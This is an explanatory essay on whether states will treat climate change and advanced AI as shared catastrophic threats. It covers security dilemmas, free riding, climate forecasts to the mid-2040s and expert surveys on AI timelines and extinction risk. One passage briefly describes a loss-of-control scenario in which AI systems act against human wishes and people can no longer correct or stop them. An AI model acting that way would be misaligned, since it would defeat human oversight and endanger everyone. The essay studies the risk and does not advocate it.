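# AI, climate change and the national interest: whether states will treat global catastrophic risks as shared threats

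## Global catastrophic risk, national interest and how they can conflict

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as the death of a large share of humanity or the collapse of many societies. Examples include severe climate change and people losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No authority governs the whole world, so states make most of the decisions that raise or lower these risks, such as how much coal to burn, whether to let companies build more capable AI, and what agreements to sign with rivals. Each leader is responsible for only one country, so it is unclear whether leaders will see a danger to everybody as a danger to their own country, and whether they will act on it if they do.

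### Catastrophic and existential risk

The threshold for calling a disaster "catastrophic" is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research on what could kill everyone, reports two thresholds. One is a disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage. The other is a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

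Existential risks are the most severe of the global catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined them as risks that could prematurely wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. This includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive. The US Congress adopted a narrower definition in 2022. Under the U.S. Code, an existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether the loss is of expected value or of potential.

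Bostrom takes his reason for keeping the two categories apart from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live throughout that time.

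A defence ministry would see little difference in national loss between a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity and one that killed everyone, because the first would almost certainly destroy its own state too. The special weight Parfit gave to extinction comes from concern for humanity and its future, not from the national interest. A government wants to know whether its own country would be ruined. Extinction would ruin every country, but a government can hope that the worst of a lesser catastrophe will happen elsewhere.

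Researchers usually discuss climate change as a catastrophic risk of this second sort. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who have written books on humanity's long-term future, both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from warming appears very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues objected in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored" and that warming could aggravate other threats.

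AI could belong to either category. AI-assisted warfare, or AI that speeds up the design of biological weapons, could be catastrophic without ending the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh links extinction most directly to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Many research leaders think this scenario highly unlikely, but a rapidly growing number think the kind of AI it requires is feasible within decades or even years. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, argues that wiping out every human would be harder than the popular picture suggests. AEI's *Global existential risks* records that, although this question was unsettled, Congress required the assessment it ordered to cover AI and sudden, severe changes to the climate alongside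 nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts.

### National interest and four meanings of survival

The national interest is what a state's leaders take to be good for the state, with its survival, territory and independence ranked first. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), for example, opens its list of aims with the continued survival and safety of the United States "as an independent, sovereign republic". Under the heading "Primacy of Nations", it states that it is natural and just for every nation to put its own interests first. It also lists among the country's "core, vital national interests" that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should drive the world forward.

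*China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a Chinese government white paper, lists the country's core interests as state power, sovereignty, national unity, territorial integrity, the people's wellbeing and sustainable development, and says China will never trade them off. It also describes all countries as aboard one ship and counts both ecosystems and AI among the domains of national security, so a shared danger can count as a national security concern, though not as the first priority.

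The words "take to be" in the definition matter because leaders can change what they count as a national interest. Jenny, a doctoral student in international relations writing for the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the great powers of the nineteenth century often saw colonies as integral to their national interest, and that few states would say so now. Survival is the interest leaders revise least, but "survival" can mean at least four things.

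- The survival of the population: the people who live in the country stay alive.
- The survival of the state: the country keeps its territory, its institutions and its independence.
- The survival of the government in power: the present rulers, or the present ruling party, stay in office.
- The survival of humanity: the species goes on, with its prospects intact.

Any of these can fail while others survive. The Soviet Union's people survived its dissolution in 1991. When a governing party loses an election, the state and its population remain. Humanity survived the epidemics that, on one estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after the European conquest.

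Official language tends to merge these meanings. The Chinese white paper calls the Party, the people and the country "an inseparable whole" and makes political security, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on government, the "lifeline" of the rest. The argument is that without Party rule China would fragment and its people would suffer. Whether or not this is true, the ranking makes it harder to adopt a policy that would protect the population but weaken the Party. Elected governments face a milder version of this conflict when a measure that would make the country safer in twenty years would lose them the next election.

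### Anarchy, relative gains and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than chaos. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that even when every state is content with what it has, cooperation benefits a state if others cooperate but may bring disaster if they do not. A sincere government cannot remove this risk by promising to cooperate, because it may change its mind and cannot bind its successors.

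Under anarchy, leaders also have reason to watch relative gains, meaning how much their state gains compared with its rivals. In Jenny's example, two states that agree to cut their nuclear arsenals each ask how much the other gets from the deal and whether their own sacrifice is larger. An agreement that would benefit both states can fail because one would gain more than the other. The White House expresses the underlying worry when it writes that the United States cannot allow any nation to become so dominant that it could threaten American interests.

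A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with a householder, who can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without alarming law-abiding neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about that but failed to see that German trade and colonies would be at Britain's mercy in any quarrel. Hostile intent was present in this case, but a security dilemma can arise without it.

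The dilemma is more severe when a state would lose more by wrongly trusting a rival. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about how much harm falling behind for a time would do, and people who fear that harm enough will race even against a rival they partly trust.

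### Public goods and free riding

A stable climate raises a different difficulty because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help provide it. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. Governments resent free riding by other governments, as when the White House complains that allies have let the United States pay for their defence.

A hypothetical example shows why a government might leave emissions cuts to others. Suppose there are twenty equal countries, and each tonne of emissions cut costs the country making the cut $60 but prevents $100 of damage, spread evenly at $5 per country. If all twenty cut one tonne, each pays $60 and avoids $100 of damage, for a net gain of $40. A country that cuts alone pays $60 to avoid $5 of damage. A country that does nothing while the other nineteen cut avoids $95 of damage for free. Each government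 therefore does best by not cutting, whatever the others do, but if none of them cut, each misses out on the $40 gain.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can model this situation with two countries, A and B, instead of twenty. Each can cooperate, by holding back, or defect, by carrying on. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

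The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Trust does not help, because A would do better by defecting even if it were certain that B would cooperate.

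In the trust game, each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Its older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau that Jervis retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which every one of them prefers to a rabbit. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
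| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the two highest payoffs have changed places, so joint cooperation is now worth 4 and exploiting a cooperative partner is worth 3. The game now has two stable outcomes, joint cooperation and joint defection, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If a lone cooperator receives −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. As in the hydrogen bomb argument, both sides may want restraint and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

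A large part of the dispute about climate change and AI is therefore about which payoff table applies. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs through penalties, side payments or repeated dealings, whereas reassurance and inspection may be enough in a trust game. Repetition makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma because a state that cheats now can expect retaliation later. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds that this works only if states can tell cooperation from defection. It also works only if the states expect to face the same choice again, as they do each year with emissions policy, but a race that ends in permanent dominance or extinction may be played only once.

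The tables leave a lot out, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. One reason for caution is that the payoffs are only what officials believe them to be. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but left out the possibility that neither would build, and concluded that Britain should build.

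### Three ways the national interest and the common danger come apart

The harm may fall unevenly. A government that expects its own country to suffer less than others, or to adapt more cheaply, has less reason to pay for prevention, even if it understands the risk and acts in good faith. Climate change is the obvious example. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022) argues that failed harvests can worsen old disputes, which could escalate into total or nuclear war. This is its reply to the view that uneven effects and adaptive technology keep climate change from being existential, though it concedes that the probability may be low. If such a war did follow, being far from the worst heat would protect a country much less than its government supposed.

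A second kind of conflict arises even if the harm falls equally on every state, because each state gains by leaving the cost of prevention to others. The twenty countries free ride in this way, and better knowledge of the danger does little to stop them. In that example, the damage from a tonne of emissions would have to rise from $100 to more than $1,200 before any one country would gain by spending $60 to cut it alone. Climate change also involves this kind of conflict.

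In the remaining case, the pursuit of national survival itself creates the danger. States may well rush AI development to protect themselves from a rival's AI, which makes an accident more likely. Burning coal has no comparable security motive. The essay in E-International Relations locates the threat in "the yearning for competition and victory" and points to American and Chinese manoeuvres over computer chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) stresses that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because losing control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all important domains, would threaten the developer as well as its rival. A country that gives up coal alone loses money, whereas leaders fear that a country that stops racing alone may lose its independence. But stopping would also remove one source of a disaster that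 would have struck that country too.

Climate change is mainly a problem of uneven harm and free riding, whereas in an AI race the main problem is that states endanger themselves by seeking security. These categories overlap. Fossil fuels have a security side, since the White House wants abundant energy to drive an economy that it calls the foundation of American military power. AI has free riders too, because a company or state can use safety research that somebody else paid for.

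People who agree on all this still disagree about what states should do and what they will do. One position is that the survival of humanity should come before national security. The political scientist Nathan Sears developed this into a security policy called existential security. A second position, held by realist theorists of international relations, is that states will keep putting national interests first because, under anarchy, nobody else will look after them. A third is that national interest, correctly understood, already calls for restraint, since even a government that cares only about its own country would lose that country in a catastrophe that spares no one.

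## Forecasts of climate change to the mid-2040s

The strength of each of these positions depends partly on how much harm governments should expect, how soon, and in which countries. Forecasters can predict global temperatures over the next twenty years fairly well. By the mid-2040s the world will probably be between 1.7°C and 2°C warmer than in 1850–1900, the usual pre-industrial baseline. It is about 1.4°C warmer now, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Forecasters know much less about how many people this warming will kill or displace, because that also depends on how rich and well governed the affected countries are by then.

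### Emissions and warming to 2100

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments are doing about emissions with what their climate goals require. The executive summary of its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published on 21 October and reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 that has the same warming effect. The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so the fall of 0.1 billion tonnes since 2024 is much too small to show that emissions have peaked. Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* gives a slightly better sign for 2026, citing an estimate that fossil-fuel CO2 emissions fell by 0.4 per cent, partly because of solar and wind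 power and partly because of the Iran conflict.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. UNEP now calls exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". For an even chance of staying under it, the world could emit only about 130 billion more tonnes of CO2, or roughly three years of current emissions, according to figures in Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*. The remaining hope for 1.5°C is therefore a temporary overshoot, in which warming exceeds the limit and people then bring it back down.

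The lowest pathway that UNEP still considers possible has a 66 per cent chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, around mid-century, and about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 (30 to 60 per cent across models). Governments' current pledges, if all kept, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. The pathway also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently. The Economist's *For the first time, climate models show the 1.5°C goal is dead* puts current removal at 2 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would take 160 years.

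Without such a turn, warming continues past 2°C. The table compares UNEP's projections for 2100, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with those of the Climate Action Tracker, an independent group of analysts, reported in News.at's *COP31*.

| If governments... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
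| also meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

A net-zero target is a country's promise to reach the point where it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. These targets are the weakest of the commitments, because most are due long after the ministers who made them will have left office.

Warming could exceed any of these figures. Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below UNEP's figure of 2.8°C and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 3.4°C. The Tracker's figures are medians, which warming has an even chance of exceeding, so its outlook for current policies is, if anything, a little hotter than UNEP's.

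### The next five years

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, combines the predictions of 13 institutes into a five-year outlook. The May edition, *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026), predicts that each year from 2026 to 2030 will be between 1.3°C and 1.9°C above the 1850–1900 average. It gives a 75 per cent chance that the five-year average will exceed 1.5°C, and less than a 1 per cent chance that any single year will exceed 2°C. The forecasters are confident because their models do well at "hindcasts", in which researchers run a model from a past date and compare its predictions with what happened.

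The Paris limit of 1.5°C refers to an average over about twenty years, so a single year above it is not a breach. Temperatures vary from year to year, largely because of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that releases ocean heat into the air. WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) reports warming of 1.47°C for January to September 2026 and adds that the present El Niño will probably be the strongest on record by December. An El Niño usually adds 0.1–0.2°C to a year's temperature, according to Financial Express' *A hotter planet, a stronger El Nino* (2026), so 2027 may well set a record. That record would be a poor guide to temperatures in 2045, because the extra heat fades when the El Niño ends.

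### Why policy matters little before 2045 and a great deal after 2050

Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes depends on total emissions over time and hardly at all on those of any single year. By UNEP's rule of thumb, five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.1°C of warming.

If the world kept emitting at this rate, it would warm by another 0.4°C by 2045. If it instead cut emissions steadily from today and reached zero in 2045, it would emit half as much over those twenty years and warm by 0.2°C. A phase-out much faster than any government is planning would therefore make the world only 0.2°C cooler in 2045. The difference would grow to 1.3°C by 2100, because continued emissions would add another 1.1°C after 2045, while warming would stop once emissions reached zero. Starting from 1.4°C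 today, continued emissions would bring total warming to 2.9°C by 2100, close to UNEP's 2.8°C for current policies.

The sum leaves out other pollutants, which matter more in the short run. Coal smoke contains sulphate particles that reflect sunlight and wash out of the air within weeks. Closing coal plants therefore removes some cooling straight away, while the benefit of the avoided CO2 builds up slowly. Cutting methane, by contrast, is the quickest way to slow warming, because methane breaks down in about a decade.

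Full climate models show the same pattern. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published these estimates in *Climate Change 2021*, with the very likely range in brackets:

| Emissions | 2021–2040 | 2041–2060 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5°C (1.2–1.7) | 1.6°C (1.2–2.0) | 1.4°C (1.0–1.8) |
| Intermediate | 1.5°C (1.2–1.8) | 2.0°C (1.6–2.5) | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) |
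| Very high | 1.6°C (1.3–1.9) | 2.4°C (1.9–3.0) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

The rows are outdated, since the top one assumed emissions cuts from about 2020 that did not happen and few researchers now expect the bottom one. But they still show when policy starts to make a large difference to temperature. The choice of row changes the temperature by 0.1°C until 2040 and by 3°C after 2080. The earlier difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

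In The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026), the climate scientist Peter Thorne puts the present rate of warming at 0.2–0.3°C per decade. Two more decades at that rate would bring warming to 1.8–2.0°C by the mid-2040s, compared with 1.7–1.8°C on UNEP's lowest pathway.

An elected government that pays for cuts now will therefore have almost no difference in the weather to show its voters for twenty years.

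### Deaths, hunger, displacement and flooding

*Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes of death, 2030s and 2050s* (World Health Organization, 2014) gives the most widely quoted estimate of deaths from climate change. WHO researchers modelled deaths in a future with medium-high emissions and compared them with deaths in the same future without climate change. They estimated about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. For 2030 they attributed 95,000 to child undernutrition, 60,000 to malaria, 48,000 to diarrhoea and 38,000 to heat among older people. The range for heat was fairly narrow, at 27,000 to 48,000. The range for undernutrition, the largest category, ran from 120,000 fewer deaths to 310,000 more, so the researchers could not be sure that climate change would increase deaths from that cause.

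WHO's number leaves out war, economic damage and most of the effects of floods, and its figure for heat now looks low. Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026) gives a preliminary count of more than 30,000 excess deaths from heatwaves, droughts and wildfires in Europe in 2026. That is nearly as many deaths on one rich continent as WHO expected warming to add worldwide in a year through heat. The comparison is rough, because a count of excess deaths includes people whom a hot summer would have killed in any climate, whereas WHO counted only the deaths that warming adds and assumed that people would partly adapt.

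At WHO's rate, 5 million people would die over twenty years, which is half the lower threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe. The higher threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than a hundred times the twenty-year total.

In *Climate Change 2022* the IPCC reports that climate change could put between 8 million and 80 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050. Both figures assume the same emissions, so the difference comes from how societies develop. In the scenario behind the low figure, poor countries develop quickly and inequality falls. The high figure comes from a scenario called "regional rivalry", in which nationalism revives and governments concentrate on their own food and energy security.

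The World Bank's *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement, Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) estimates that between 44 million and 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of water shortages, falling crop yields and rising seas. Its model assumes that people tend to move to places with better conditions, and compares where they settle with and without climate change. The low figure requires both low emissions and development that reaches the poor. Up to 86 million of the migrants would be in sub-Saharan Africa. The model covers six mostly developing regions and leaves out anyone who crosses a border or flees a sudden disaster, so it does not estimate how many people will arrive at European or American borders.

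Flooding is the easiest of the four to predict because sea level responds slowly to warming. Financial Express reports that the sea is rising by 3.9 millimetres a year, up from 2.4 in the decade after 1993. At the current rate it would rise about 8 centimetres in twenty years, but the total will probably be higher because the rise is speeding up.

Even a small rise in sea level can greatly increase flooding in some places. Vitousek and colleagues (2017), in *Doubling of coastal flooding frequency within decades due to sea-level rise*, combined tides, waves and storm surges to estimate how often the water passes a given height. They found that a rise of 10 to 20 centimetres, which they expected by 2050 at the latest, would more than double the frequency of extreme water levels in the tropics. In much of the tropics, a once-in-fifty-years flood is only slightly higher than an ordinary high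 tide, so a few extra centimetres turn many ordinary high waters into floods. The difference is much larger on stormy northern coasts. Some 900 million people live in low-lying coastal areas, according to the WMO figure in ABC Color's *ONU* (2026).

### How the harm falls on different countries

Atoll states such as Tuvalu, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives consist of coral islands a metre or two above the sea, and their survival as states is in question by the mid-2040s. *Most atolls will be uninhabitable by the mid-21st century because of sea-level rise exacerbating wave-driven flooding* (Storlazzi et al., 2018) modelled waves on Roi-Namur, an island in the Marshalls. It found that by mid-century at the latest, waves would wash over the island so often that salt would spoil most of its drinkable groundwater.

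The land itself may last longer. Kench, Ford and Owen (2018), in *Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways for atoll nations*, compared images of Tuvalu's 101 islands over four decades in which local sea level rose at twice the global average rate. Total land area grew by 2.9 per cent, because waves deposit sand and broken coral as well as removing them. But an island can keep its area and still run out of fresh water, in which case its people must depend on desalination or leave.

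Rich northern states are far less vulnerable. Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits*, used death records from 40 countries to estimate how temperature affects mortality at different ages and incomes, and projected the effects worldwide to 2100. Both extreme cold and extreme heat kill, so places that are cold today gain from milder winters, while hot and poor places lose heavily. Wealth also protects people by paying for air conditioning, sea walls and hospitals. The IPCC found that death rates from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 were fifteen times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

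The advantage for countries such as Canada and Norway is smaller than these results suggest, although their finance ministers could read them as a reason to wait. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change, demographic and adaptation scenarios in 854 European cities* (Masselot et al., 2025) found that, unless Europeans adapt to heat, warming causes more heat deaths than it prevents cold deaths in every scenario tested, with the Mediterranean worst affected.

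Many powerful states are also quite vulnerable to climate change. A single heatwave in April 2026 exposed about 146.5 million people in India to extreme heat, according to an estimate in Qazinform. India is the world's third-largest emitter and has nuclear weapons, so its choices affect every other country. Tuvalu, by contrast, emits too little to affect how much warming it faces.

### Tipping points: the Atlantic overturning circulation

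Everything so far assumes that harm grows roughly in step with temperature. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change feeds on itself and continues even if the warming that started it stops. Business Today's *Earth nearing climate red line* lists three that worry UNEP: destabilisation of major ice sheets, decline of the Amazon rainforest, and disruption of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation.

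This circulation carries warm, salty water north along the surface of the Atlantic. Near Greenland and Iceland the water loses heat to the air. Cold, salty water is dense, so it sinks and flows back south at depth, and more warm water moves north to replace it. Warming reduces the sinking because the surface water stays warmer and rain and melting ice dilute its salt, both of which make it lighter. When less water sinks, the current brings less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still. Past some threshold, this loop could sustain itself until the sinking stopped.

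North-western Europe would then become much colder, particularly in winter, and tropical rain belts would shift south, away from farmers who depend on them. The countries most likely to escape harm from gradual warming would be among the worst hit.

Researchers disagree widely about when the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, looked for this pattern in sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 and estimated a collapse between 2025 and 2095, with a central date around 2057. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, varied the data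 and assumptions used in this kind of method. Their dates ranged from 2050 to 8065, so the historical record can't reliably date a collapse.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse gas levels or to large amounts of fresh water in the North Atlantic. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but did not stop in any of them, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water up to the surface. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, followed model runs past 2100, where most studies stop. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of the runs with high emissions, 37 per cent of those with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent of those with low emissions.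 In these runs the deep mixing of water in the far north typically failed first, within the next few decades, and the shutdown followed 50 to 100 years later. The models leave out some of the meltwater from Greenland, so they may underestimate the risk of a shutdown.

A collapse before 2045 therefore looks unlikely, and the IPCC's 2021 assessment concluded with medium confidence that none would occur before 2100. But the world could pass the threshold in the next twenty years without anyone being able to tell. Governments in 2045 could then find that cutting emissions can no longer prevent a collapse that most of their voters would not live to see.

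### The dispute over worst cases

Kemp and colleagues, in *Climate Endgame* (2022), accused researchers of neglecting worst cases such as this. They pointed out that IPCC reports discuss warming of 3°C or above far less, relative to its likelihood, than warming of 1.5°C and 2°C. They also thought that studying one harm at a time misses how harms combine. For example, a drought could raise food prices, which could bring down a government and lead a neighbour to send in troops. They also noted that about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. With high emissions and fast population growth, that number could reach 2 billion by 2070, including people in two nuclear-armed states.

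Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that climate science has, if anything, studied extremes too much. Researchers have done a huge number of studies on very high emissions scenarios that now look implausible, and journalists often present the results as predictions of where the world is heading.

Both sides have a point, because they are counting different kinds of paper. There are many papers on what 4°C of warming would do to maize or coral, but few on what 3°C would do to relations between India and Pakistan. The second kind is harder to write and matters more to a defence ministry. UNEP estimates a 10 per cent chance of warming above 3.4°C, so researchers can justify studying high temperatures without assuming an implausible emissions scenario.

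Hardly any of this concerns extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used his own judgement, not a model, to put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. His main reason was that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas would never become so hot and humid that people die because they cannot cool themselves by sweating. No forecast for the 2040s comes close to that much warming.

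Ord and Kemp's group disagree less than this suggests. Ord also thinks climate change raises other risks, including war between great powers, and he does not intend his 1 in 1,000 estimate to settle how large that effect is. Nobody has measured it, so a government that feels safe from the direct effects of warming has no good estimate of how much to discount the indirect ones.

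## Forecasts of AI risk to the mid-2040s

Forecasts about AI cover when it will outperform humans at most work and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Someone can expect such AI within five years and think it will be safe, or expect it in forty years and think it will probably kill everyone. Forecasters have a poor track record on timing and none on catastrophe.

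### When AI might outperform people at most work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a poll the institute released in June 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as the human.

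The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this would come by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The median superforecaster's 50 per cent date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Interpolating between these gives roughly 30 per cent by 2045.

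AI researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts since 2016 give earlier dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports when they thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. But researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098. The two dates should be close, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can surely do every job, but they are 56 years apart and AI Impacts does not know why.

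In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive by making five guesses at how much computing power it would take to train, one of them based on the human brain, and calculating when companies would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but argues that her date was about twenty years too late.

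Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14 per cent on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

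This is a weaker reason to expect AGI before 2050 than it looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted AI test scores about equally well. Many who give late dates expected the scores to rise but doubt that high scores mean AI can do people's jobs. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. Still, the panel answered in April and May, before AI's most striking results in mathematics, and its 30 per cent estimate for 2045 is probably too low.

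The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. AI has to outperform professionals in every office occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where that takes longest. An AI that was excellent at hacking and AI research but mediocre at running a primary school would not count as AGI, but it could do a great deal of damage.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

Researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by asking people for their opinions, because they can't estimate it by counting past catastrophes. They define an outcome, usually set a deadline, and ask each person how likely it is, as a percentage. They tend to report the median because a few very high answers pull up the mean.

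In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered the best-known survey of this kind, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues published in 2025. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. One version of the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer to that version as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. It also reports that the audience of an event at Harvard about AI risk gave a median answer of around 50 per cent to almost the same question. The audience's figure was presumably higher because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

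Worried people may also be more likely to answer surveys. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, only about 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied, and it thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10 per cent. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of these researchers said 1 per cent or less and another quarter said 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

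In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow such gaps through argument. Experts and superforecasters debated in teams for months but barely changed each other's minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) quotes the experts' figure.

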